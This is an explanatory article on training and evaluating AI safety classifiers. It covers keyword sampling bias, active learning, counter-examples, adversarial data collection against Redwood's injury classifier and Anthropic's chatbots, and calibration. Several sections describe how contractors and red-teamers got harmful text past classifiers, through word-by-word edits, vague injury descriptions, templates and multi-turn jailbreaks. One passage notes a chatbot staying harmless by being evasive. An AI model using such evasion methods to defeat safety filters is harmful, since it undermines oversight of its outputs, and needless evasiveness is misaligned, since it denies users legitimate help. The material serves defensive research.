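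Redwood also upsampled injurious snippets, repeating them up to five times in training. This gives the rarer class more weight but adds no new kinds of injury. It seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Both upsampling and enrichment can push scores above the true frequency of harm in ordinary use.

### What classifiers learn from keyword samples

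Keyword searches have been common for years in research on online abuse, and their side effects are easiest to see there. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets. The most frequently used one contained 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected by searching for words likely to appear alongside abuse. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators, and many of those were sexist. As a result, "football" and "announcer" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

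Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5 per cent were abusive.

A test set taken from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this problem, because "football" predicts abuse there too. On such a test, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over abusive and harmless tweets, was 0.80. Removing 25 words that had nothing to do with abuse lowered the score to 0.75. On the other five datasets, the classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Some of that drop may be due to different definitions of abuse, since different teams labelled the datasets. The football result is harder to explain that way, because no sensible definition would make most tweets about sport abusive.

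The search had also returned many tweets from the same few people. More than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99 per cent of the racist ones came from a single account. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising one person's favourite subjects and phrasing. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, which takes almost no effort.

A weakness of their comparison is that the datasets came from different websites and were also sampled differently. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these two factors by drawing both random and topic-based samples from one source, then doing the same with another. They drew the topic-based samples by searching for words such as "immigration" and "feminism".

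| Source | F1 on abusive posts, random sample | F1 on abusive posts, topic-based sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments, a news comment platform | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source matters more than the sampling method, and the table supports this. They put the effect of sampling at about 1 per cent, which roughly matches the difference in overall accuracy on Civil Comments, but the gaps on abusive posts were 5 and 14 points. They also tested each classifier on the kind of sample it was trained on, so the results show that abuse is harder to detect in topic-based samples, but not how well the classifiers would handle ordinary comments.

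### The harm that a search leaves out

A keyword search can also exclude harmful posts. Random sampling would cover those posts but is highly inefficient, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how much a search missed on Nigerian Twitter. They used 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for frequently targeted groups to select 1,607 tweets for labelling. They also had people label 30,000 random tweets.

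They selected a further 2,500 tweets by active learning, which uses the current classifier's scores to choose what people label next. They first trained a classifier on the keyword sample. Then, in each of 25 rounds, they had people label 100 of the tweets it scored highly, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier.

| Sample | Share hateful | Hateful tweets that contained none of the keywords |
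|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | About a third | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 25% | 72.5% |
| Random | 0.16% | 93.8% |

The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, and 46 of them contained none of the 134 keywords, so the keyword search would have missed almost all the hate that people encountered. Active learning started from the same keywords but went well beyond them, and the tweets it found were still hateful about 150 times as often as random ones.

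The greater variety also produced better classifiers. The researchers cut the keyword and active learning samples to the same size and the same share of hateful tweets, then trained several models on each. The models trained on the active learning sample did significantly better on random tweets. The improvement was consistent across models, but its size is uncertain because the test included only 49 hateful tweets.

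The kinds of hate a dataset covers may matter more than the number of labelled examples. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They compared the groups that existing datasets focused on with the groups that people actually attacked. Publicly available classifiers performed better when the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76, but the number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. Political hate, the most notable gap, made up 66 per cent of hateful German tweets, but researchers had paid it much less attention.

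The correlation is based on only twelve samples, and the performance measure makes it harder to interpret. That measure, the same summary of precision and recall that OpenAI used to compare its model with Perspective, tends to be higher where harm is more common. India had the highest rate of hate speech, the best detection results and a relatively good match between datasets and real targets, so some of the apparent benefit of a good match could come from the higher rate of hate speech.

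### OpenAI's three streams

Active learning needs a classifier to start from, but OpenAI had difficulty finding public data to train one for self-harm. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the first examples. Their prompts specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and a required word, for example "camera". One prompt also banned the phrase "self-harm" because it would have made the examples too easy to recognise. Later, they added generated examples amounting to twice their existing labelled data, with labels taken from the prompts instead of from people, and the classifier got worse.

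Once they had a working classifier, they regularly scored a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic and used three streams to select examples for labelling:

- The random stream ignored the scores.
- The high-score stream picked at random from examples that scored above a threshold in some category.
- The uncertain stream took the examples that scored closest to 0.5.

The high-score stream supplies most of the obviously harmful texts, as well as harmless ones that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful. The uncertain stream supplies texts that the classifier can't classify confidently, and labeling these is likely to improve it more. Markov and colleagues changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

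They also kept common types of text from crowding out rarer ones by grouping examples that shared certain metadata and weighting each group by the square root of its size. Suppose 10,000 examples came from one app and 100 from another. If examples were chosen in proportion to those numbers, people would label 100 from the first app for every one from the second. Square-root weighting reduces that ratio to 10 to 1.

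To test the method, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of selection. In each round, they scored 500,000 examples from OpenAI's traffic, selected about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the classifier. They ran the same procedure with purely random selection for comparison.

| Label | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | About 40% |
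| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Much of the overall increase came from sexual content, which was already the most common category. Self-harm still made up less than 2 per cent of the selected examples, but 10,000 labels would now yield about 185 cases instead of nine. The largest multiplier, 22 for hateful threats, is also the least certain because three rounds produced only about 6,000 examples, and the random selection probably contained just two of these threats.

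Active learning improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the experiment didn't test the streams separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The reliability of the results for the rarest categories also depends on how OpenAI chose the roughly 5,500 validation examples. A random sample of that size would contain about two self-harm prompts, so either OpenAI added more or the self-harm result rests on a few cases.

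### Why keep labelling random examples

Random examples are worth labelling even though few of them are harmful, because the other two streams, like OpenAI's audits, miss harmful content that the classifier doesn't already recognise. If the classifier gives a new coded insult a score of 0.01, neither stream will send it to labellers, and without random examples the next version will make the same mistake.

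Of the three kinds of examples, only random ones are chosen without using the score, but a team that labels them finds new harms slowly. If the coded insult appears once in 10,000 messages and the team labels 5,000 random messages a month, it will find the insult about once every two months. A team that hears about the insult from users or moderators should search for it directly.

The random stream is a more dependable sample of ordinary use, so the classifier learns from recipes, homework and computer code that would rarely score high enough for the other streams. It also lets the team estimate the base rate without correcting for how the examples were chosen. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) found that nearly all of the 63 datasets it reviewed were unrepresentative of the settings where people would use the classifiers.

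Harmless examples need to be varied too. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that many of the harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset were about topics specific to Wikipedia. Removing those topics improved results on other datasets without making the classifier worse on Wikipedia. They recommend grouping a collection by topic before labelling, so that a team doesn't pay for thousands of labels that do little to help the classifier on other sites.

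### Labelling just inside the threshold

OpenAI's uncertain stream selects examples that score near 0.5, but an operator may use a very different threshold. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris recommends labelling examples that the classifier only just accepts. Suppose the system rejects every completion with a score above 0.01, meaning an estimated chance of harm above 1 per cent. If the scores are calibrated, labelling 1,000 completions that score 0.009 would find about nine harmful ones that the classifier missed, while labelling 1,000 that score 0.001 would find about one.

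Shlegeris describes Redwood's 2021 classifier as "extremely uncalibrated" and says that a score of 0.10 meant a much lower actual chance of injury. If higher scores generally mean more danger, the completions just inside the threshold are still the best place to look for misses, but a team can't assume they contain nine times as many.

They may also contain only a small share of all the misses. In a hypothetical set of accepted completions, most score far below the threshold:

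| Rated safe | Completions | Misses per 1,000 labels | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 1 | 100 |

A team that labelled only the top row would need few labels to find each miss, but it would overlook more than 90 per cent of the misses. The overlooked misses would also be the classifier's most confident errors, which may involve kinds of harm it doesn't detect at all.

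Shlegeris sees no point in labelling completions that the classifier already rejects. That suits a story filter, but a chatbot operator also needs to know when the chatbot refuses reasonable requests, so the operator should label examples on both sides of the classifier's threshold.

The method also finds fewer mistakes per label as the classifier improves. Redwood later set its thresholds at about 0.002. If the scores were calibrated, only about two in 1,000 completions scoring just under that level would contain an injury. Finding hundreds of mistakes this way would be expensive, which is one reason to pay people to write examples that fool the classifier.

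### Is there a free lunch?

Shlegeris argues that there is "kind of a no-free-lunch theorem" against using a second model to find a classifier's mistakes at lower labelling cost, by labelling examples that the second model rates harmful and the classifier rates safe. If the second model has information that the classifier lacks, the operator could run both on every example and immediately get a better classifier. Any signal that helps find mistakes to label could also help prevent them in use.

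He gives another example from the story filter. If the classifier has rejected 99 completions of a prompt and then accepts the hundredth, that acceptance is more likely than usual to be a mistake. Redwood could send such completions to labellers, but it could also make the filter stricter after each rejection.

The argument is right that if a clue changes the probability that an accepted example is harmful, a classifier that uses the clue well will be at least as good as one that ignores it. But the argument is informal, and Shlegeris notes an important exception, which is that running several models on every example may be too slow or expensive. In that case, a team can run them on a sample, label the disagreements and train a single fast classifier on the results.

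A clue can also be good enough to guide labelling but too weak to justify blocking anything. Suppose a classifier has passed 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A second model picks out 2,000 of the 100,000 messages, 40 of them harmful. Labelling these 2,000 would find 40 misses, while labelling 2,000 at random would find about two. But blocking all 2,000 would stop 1,960 harmless messages to catch the 40. Even after adding the second model's score to the classifier, the operator might be unable to tell which of the 2,000 to block.

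The labels provide information that neither model has. Once people have separated the 40 harmful messages from the 1,960 harmless ones, the classifier can learn the difference. The team has paid for 2,000 labels, but it has paid far less per mistake found than it would have with random selection.

Some clues also arrive too late to use in the system. Users of social networks can report a post only after someone has seen it. Their reports can't prevent that first exposure, but the company can use them to choose which posts to label.

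Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood ran into a more serious form of the problem when they tried to have a language model write examples that would fool their classifier. They had no automatic way to tell whether an example contained an injury, and they reasoned that a model that could tell reliably would itself be a better classifier. Instead, they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for writing snippets on which the two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had raised a false alarm, not because the other had missed an injury. The snippets also became repetitive. The team didn't collect rigorous data on this attempt, so it shows that the approach is difficult but not that it can't work.

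In 2026 projects such as *Paved with True Intents* and *Guarding with Judgment*, guard model developers also used conflicts between model outputs and existing labels to choose which examples people should recheck. This method requires existing labels, so it is better suited to correcting a dataset than to finding new harms in unlabelled traffic.

### False patterns and counter-examples

Even when a dataset has plenty of harmful examples, a classifier can learn to treat certain words or sentence patterns as harmful because they appear mostly in those examples. OpenAI's model could learn to flag anything of the form "X is hateful". It also scored the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. Internal testers found that a "#" could raise the hate score. Many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets,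 where hashtags are common.

Markov and colleagues looked for such patterns by removing pieces of text from training examples, one at a time, until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the part that mattered most to the score. The team used other companies' classifiers and keyword lists to estimate that about 97 per cent of these fragments were actually unsafe. The estimate is only partly reassuring, because another classifier may have learned the same false patterns, and a fragment can be a slur that the full text quotes to criticise it.

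A pattern that is reliable in one country can be wrong in another. In the Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "how are you", because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English.

The usual remedy is to add counter-examples, which are harmless texts that contain the misleading words. Wiegand and colleagues suggest collecting random tweets that mention football or sport, since few of them will be abusive. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reviews research in which adding harmless sentences with the same vocabulary somewhat reduced racial bias. A team that already selects high-scoring texts for labeling will find some counter-examples among them without a separate search. In *HateDay*, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample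 were offensive but not hateful.

OpenAI wrote many of its counter-examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group and harmless if it was an object, such as "black blanket". These contrastive examples share most of their words but have different labels, so the classifier can't rely on "selfish" or "black" alone. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones, and later added another 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. The table again gives the area under the precision-recall curve, measured on examples from that traffic.

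| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With traffic examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped with hateful content, but the score for extremely graphic violence fell by almost half. Examples from real traffic brought larger gains in all three categories. No version of the experiment used traffic examples without synthetic ones, so it can't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful once OpenAI had enough real data.

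A higher score on hateful content also doesn't prove that the classifier treats groups more fairly. In Markov and colleagues' templates, every sentence about a group is hateful and every sentence about an object is harmless. A classifier could label them all correctly by checking only for the name of a group, which is the mistake OpenAI was trying to correct. To prevent this, the training data would also need harmless sentences about the same groups, such as "Latino voters queued before dawn". Markov and colleagues report that their synthetic data only partly reduced the bias. The model could still give text a higher hate score for containing "gay" and a higher sexual score for containing "her".

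## Paying people to find the classifier's mistakes

A good classifier makes so few mistakes on ordinary text that finding one there takes a very long time. The first classifier in Redwood's final comparison, trained without adversarial examples, passed about 73,000 snippets in the ordinary test set, of which only two contained an injury. A labeller reading only the passed snippets, at two a minute, would need about 300 hours to find one miss. Contractors who tried to fool the same classifier using an editing tool needed 13 minutes to find one.

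In adversarial data collection, a team pays people to write or edit harmful examples until the classifier passes one. The writers can usually see how the classifier responds, so they learn which changes help. Other people then check that the example is harmful, because a classifier that passes a harmless text has made no mistake. The team adds the results to the training data, retrains the classifier and asks people to attack the new version.

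### What attacks add to ordinary examples

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, compared adversarial examples with the same number of ordinary ones. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. They collected 1,000 of these messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 on offensive messages for three versions of the classifier.

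| Test | Original classifier | With ordinary examples | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The original classifier scores zero on the adversarial messages because workers could only submit messages that it had missed. The other two columns show that adversarial examples helped much more against attacks than the same number of ordinary ones, probably because they contained different language. About 18 per cent of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3 per cent in every adversarial round. Workers also used more negation and figurative language, which a classifier can't detect from a list of bad words.

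Despite the improvement, the version trained on attacks did worse than the original on Wikipedia comments, while the version trained on ordinary examples did only slightly worse. A team that tested its classifier only against new attacks wouldn't notice this.

### Redwood's three rounds

Redwood's contractors had a harder classifier to fool, because it was already good at recognising injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each.

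| Round | Who wrote the snippets | Training snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | GPT-3, from the contractors' snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors, editing existing violent snippets | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors wrote a prompt and a completion, checked the classifier's score, and could submit the snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. Labellers found an injury in fewer than half of the submitted snippets. Some of the rest may have been labelled "Unsure", but the low rate suggests that the writers were often more convinced of the injury than the labellers, who had no stake in the answer.

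For the second round, GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' snippets with new names and details. For each snippet, the researchers kept five to ten versions that the classifier passed, and had people label them. Labellers had to read about five paraphrases to find one with an injury, but this took much less time than writing one. In AXRP's interview, Ziegler describes the method as a way to get more out of a fixed amount of human time. The paraphrases made up two-thirds of the adversarial data, although they could add little variety because each retold an attack a contractor had already invented.

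The editing tool in the third round highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. Contractors could also edit the text freely. They had to make sure the snippet still described an injury, which the tool couldn't check.

Ziegler and colleagues measured what each round contributed by training four classifiers, one without adversarial examples and one after each round. They removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers had 166,210 training snippets and any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

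### The test: twice as long to find a miss

For the main test, contractors spent 14 days attacking the four classifiers with the editing tool. Each day, Redwood randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without telling them which one it was. Other contractors checked that each successful snippet contained an injury. The researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool.

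| Average time per successful example | No adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed either way, though the last figure is quite uncertain. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, and the attacks that fooled it usually fooled the earlier ones too. This suggests the training corrected some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

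However, twice the time is still only 26 minutes, so a determined person could get several descriptions of injuries past the filter in a morning.

On ordinary stories, each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, so adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test could hardly have detected an improvement, because halving the misses would have meant catching one more injury. The result is better evidence that adversarial training did not seriously harm performance. False alarms also stayed at about a quarter of harmless snippets, so Redwood avoided the kind of drop in performance that Dinan and colleagues saw on Wikipedia comments.

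### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood's first announcement of these results was more enthusiastic than the results justified, as Ziegler (username dmz) acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but they "fell well short of that target". Redwood added a note to the original announcement and said it regretted giving a misleading impression.

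One reason was that the classifier still missed obvious injuries. After about an hour with the editing tool, a Redwood researcher found a snippet in which a character unambiguously dies. Another blatant example, described in the reassessment, took about 40 minutes. The final classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even Redwood's very strict filter. The contractors took 26 minutes per example, and most of their examples described injuries indirectly. The two blatant examples therefore suggest that, for someone who knew how, getting a plain description of death past the classifier wasn't much harder than getting an indirect injury past it.

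The classifier also hadn't learned to recognise its adversarial training data as harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless. Ziegler and colleagues report that 62 per cent of the corresponding training data contained injuries, while dmz reports 79 per cent, and neither explains the difference. At either rate, the classifier should have scored far more of the rewrites above 0.5.

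This failure matters less for Redwood's filter, because the filter rejected anything that scored above about 0.002. A rewrite that scored 0.03 could count as harmless at the higher threshold and still be blocked. But the gap between the thresholds also weakened Redwood's data collection. Contractors could submit snippets that scored just under 0.05, many of which the final filter would have rejected, so some of the "mistakes" Redwood paid for may not have been mistakes by the standard it eventually used. The final test, however, used the strict thresholds.

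dmz blames the poor fit mainly on the size of the models, which were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Simply repeating those examples didn't help. Ziegler and colleagues had tried including them three to five times as often, with an effect that "seemed close to zero".

dmz doesn't conclude that adversarial training fails, because the way Redwood carried it out could explain the weak results. That seems fair, but it also means that the project can't show how well a better version would have worked.

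### What the contractors were asked to do

Redwood told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious. A contractor might start with a clear stabbing that scores 0.9. They can keep the stabbing clear and search for wording that the classifier gets wrong, or they can make the stabbing vaguer until a reader can only just infer it. Each version counts as one success, but the vaguer one will usually be easier to write, because removing details that reveal the injury to a reader also lowers the classifier's score.

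Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, and many only implied an injury or referred to a past one. dmz doesn't blame the contractors, who had followed their instructions. But training on such examples mainly teaches a classifier where Redwood drew the line between injury and no injury. It does much less to keep the classifier from missing a plainly described death, the kind of failure Redwood most wanted to prevent.

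The incentive also makes one of Redwood's more encouraging findings harder to interpret. A researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled, and those on the later versions were somewhat milder. This may be because the worst weaknesses had gone, or because contractors facing a tougher classifier wrote more borderline examples to get anything past it. The blatant examples that researchers found make the second explanation at least as plausible.

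Contractors also reused the same ideas. Surge AI, which supplied many of them, chose people with creative writing experience, some understanding of AI and the patience to keep trying. In its promotional account, Surge says that simple tricks failed at first and that the team could "double down" once it found approaches that worked. Repeating a successful approach is a sensible way to fool a classifier, but it reveals few of the classifier's other weaknesses, because the hundredth snippet built on the same idea adds little to the first ten.

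Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the editing tool, so a contractor who found an approach that worked could repeat it on thousands of snippets. A single training run took only 12 hours on one graphics processor, but getting new examples labelled quickly enough may have been harder. Frequent updates would also have frustrated contractors who had just learned how to beat the previous version.

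### The same habits in other projects

Repetition also occurred outside Redwood, in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Trained annotators wrote hate speech and harmless text to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each of four rounds. In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence and changed only the group it mentioned. They did this partly to cover many groups, which was useful, and partly to raise the model's error rate. The researchers banned these templates because models easily learn to recognise them.

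Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that some crowd workers used templates to write attacks on Anthropic's chatbots. Most workers were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, regardless of the quality of their attacks, so they could earn more per hour by changing two words in an old attack than by writing a new one. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, so their habits shaped most of the data.

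After each message in those attacks, the worker saw two replies from the chatbot and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is and so does much the same job as a safety classifier. In one setup, the chatbot generated 16 replies and the system kept the two that the preference model rated least harmful. This setup was the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

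The dataset is large, but its labels are uncertain. Ganguli and colleagues left workers to decide for themselves what counted as "harmful". When three reviewers judged whether 1,000 of the attacks had succeeded, their agreement with the original attackers and each other was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale. Reducing the scale to yes or no and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised kappa to 0.55. Some attacks also asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough to judge the replies. A team that wants to train a classifier on such data has to have it relabelled under a written policy, or the classifier will learn each attacker's own idea of success.

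### Would the remedies work?

dmz suggests rewarding contractors for severity, so that a plain description of death would earn more than an ambiguous remark about an old wound. This directly addresses the incentive that produced borderline examples. It requires someone to rate severity, however, and contractors would soon learn what impresses the rater. A bonus for gore could fill the dataset with lurid scenes while leaving out quieter but equally serious harms, such as a poisoning. It would also expose both writers and checkers to worse material.

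A narrower definition of failure might achieve much of the same effect without a bonus. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler says he wishes Redwood had reserved "failure" for clear cases and trained the classifier on a wider set that included doubtful ones. The classifier would then learn to be cautious about borderline cases, but contractors couldn't count them as successful attacks. The test would also be easier to interpret, because every successful attack would be something Redwood really wanted to stop.

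dmz also recommends collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each, so that a tactic stops working soon after someone discovers it. The evidence from Vidgen and colleagues is encouraging. Over four rounds, annotators found the model harder to trick, and its accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60 to 95 per cent. But the model also received about 10,000 new examples per round, and the kinds of examples changed. To isolate the effect of frequent retraining, a team would have to collect the same number of attacks against a fixed classifier and a regularly updated one.

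Frequent retraining could also teach the classifier to recognise the attackers' writing instead of the harm. dmz suspects that this explains much of Redwood's apparent progress, since text edited word by word to lower a score can look odd. More rounds might eventually force contractors to write attacks that look like ordinary stories, as dmz hopes, but only if they can still find such attacks.

Vidgen and colleagues took two precautions against such shortcuts. From the second round, half of their entries were contrastive examples like OpenAI's, small edits that reversed the label, so the classifier couldn't infer the label from the writer's style alone. They also tested the model on held-out annotators, whose writing it had never seen. In the second round, performance was high when the same annotators wrote the training and test examples, but dropped substantially with held-out annotators.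 From then on, they used held-out annotators in all their evaluations. Any team that trains on attacks should do the same, since otherwise its test scores may reflect how well the classifier has learned its contractors' writing styles.

The case for more varied attackers is even stronger. Redwood's researchers used different approaches from the contractors and found worse failures. Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd workers' data. The crowd workers also never asked the chatbots for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. At both organizations, the people who found something new knew the system well, so hiring a few specialists might help more than hiring another hundred contractors or crowd workers.

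### People and automated attackers

Paying people for half an hour per mistake only makes sense if software can't find the same mistakes more cheaply. Redwood tried several published automated methods, which Ziegler thought had some value but were generally weak. People still had to check the results for injuries.

Language models have since made automated attacks much more practical, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers were trained partly on such attacks. But people still find weaknesses. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) presents 537 attacks that people built up over several messages, and reports that the chatbot defences of the time were not robust to this kind of attack. People who attacked Constitutional Classifiers++ in 2026 found two serious vulnerabilities in the improved version, which had been trained on synthetic data. Human attackers can therefore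 find gaps left by synthetic training data, though an automated attacker might have found the same two vulnerabilities.

Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the success and variety of manual and automated attacks. For a safety classifier, the most useful comparison would give both methods the same budget, including the cost of checking the results, and count the kinds of failure that only one of them found. If an automated attacker produces 10,000 candidates and 100 are real misses, people still have to read the other 9,900 unless the team trusts another model to reject them. A human attacker who finds ten misses in a day could be better value if those ten reveal a weakness that none of the 10,000 candidates exposed.

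## What the classifier's scores mean

In 2021, Redwood put its story filter online for readers to try to break, with the cut-off at a "10% chance of injury". The actual chance at that score was much lower, but Shlegeris doesn't say how much lower, or why, in *Redwood Research's current project*. Part of such a gap usually comes from the difference between the training data and ordinary use, and you can estimate that part from the base rate in each.

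### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(harmful | score = s) = s

No dataset has enough examples that score exactly 0.137 to check this directly, so researchers group examples with similar scores into bins. In this hypothetical test, 1,000 examples fall into three bins.

| Scores | Examples | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
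| 0 to 0.33 | 800 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 150 | 0.50 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point or bar, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful examples on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the scores are too high. A point above the diagonal would mean that the scores in that bin are too low, which is worse for an operator who lets low-scoring messages through. The number of examples in each bin also matters. The top bin has only 50, so its share of harmful examples could easily have been 0.60 or 0.80 by chance.

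Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of examples in each bin:

ECE = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent

A classifier with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. In the example, 96 of the 1,000 items are harmful, so suppose a classifier gave every item a score of 0.096. Its only point on the diagram would lie on the diagonal, and its ECE would be zero, but it couldn't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

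ECE also depends heavily on how many easy examples the test includes. If the team added 9,000 harmless recipes and homework questions, and the classifier scored them all 0, ECE would fall from 6.4 to 0.64 per cent. The classifier would still be 20 points out on the examples an operator most needs to judge. When harm is rare, a low ECE on ordinary traffic can therefore mostly reflect how easy the traffic is.

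The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), avoids the first problem. If every example in the table had its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.066, compared with 0.087 for the classifier that always outputs 0.096. Lower is better, so the informative classifier does better despite its poor calibration. Negative log-likelihood, another common measure, penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

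Most studies of guard models calculate ECE from the guard's confidence in its decision instead of from its harm score. A harm score of 0.1 becomes a "safe" decision with confidence 0.9, and the researchers check how often such decisions are correct. This can hide errors in the harm scores. Suppose a guard gives 100 prompts a harm score of 0.9, and 80 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 a score of 0.1, and none of those are harmful. All 200 decisions have confidence 0.9, and 180 of them (90%) are correct, so the ECE is zero. But both groups were 10 percentage points less likely to be harmful than their scores indicated.

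### Correcting for a changed base rate

The correction is easiest to follow in odds, the number of harmful examples for each harmless one. A base rate of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If certain wording is 20 times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones, by Bayes' rule the odds that a text with that wording is harmful are 20 times the base odds.

A classifier learns this relationship from its training data, so its score includes the training set's base odds. To correct the score for ordinary use, divide by those odds and multiply by the base odds in use:

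true odds = score odds × (deployment base odds ÷ training base odds)

Figures from Ziegler and colleagues (2022) show how large the correction can be. Their initial training set had 10 per cent injurious snippets, which they upsampled by up to five times. With five copies of each injurious snippet, a set of 100 would become 50 injurious and 90 harmless snippets, or about 36 per cent injurious, for training base odds of 0.56. In their unselected test set, 2.4 per cent were injurious, for odds of 0.025. The correction therefore multiplies the score odds by about 0.044.

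| Score | Corrected chance of injury |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.009% |
| 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 28% |

A score of 0.10 means about one injury in 200 snippets, not one in ten. Much of the difference comes from upsampling. Without the repeated snippets, a score of 0.10 would have corresponded to a 2.4 per cent chance of injury. Upsampling fivefold multiplies the training odds by five, so dividing the score odds by five undoes its effect on the scores.

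This is only an illustration, because the 2021 classifier was a different model and Shlegeris doesn't report the base rate of its training data. The upsampling figure is an upper limit, so 36 per cent may be too high even for the later model. But a correction of this size is consistent with his remark that the actual chance was much lower.

The chance that a completion with a given score contains an injury also depends on who is using the system. Shlegeris estimated that less than 1 per cent of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, because most fiction isn't fight scenes. Someone trying to break the demonstration would have typed in fight scenes. If 30 per cent of the completions for such prompts contained an injury, the same score of 0.10 would correspond to a chance of about 8 per cent, which is close to the figure given in the demonstration.

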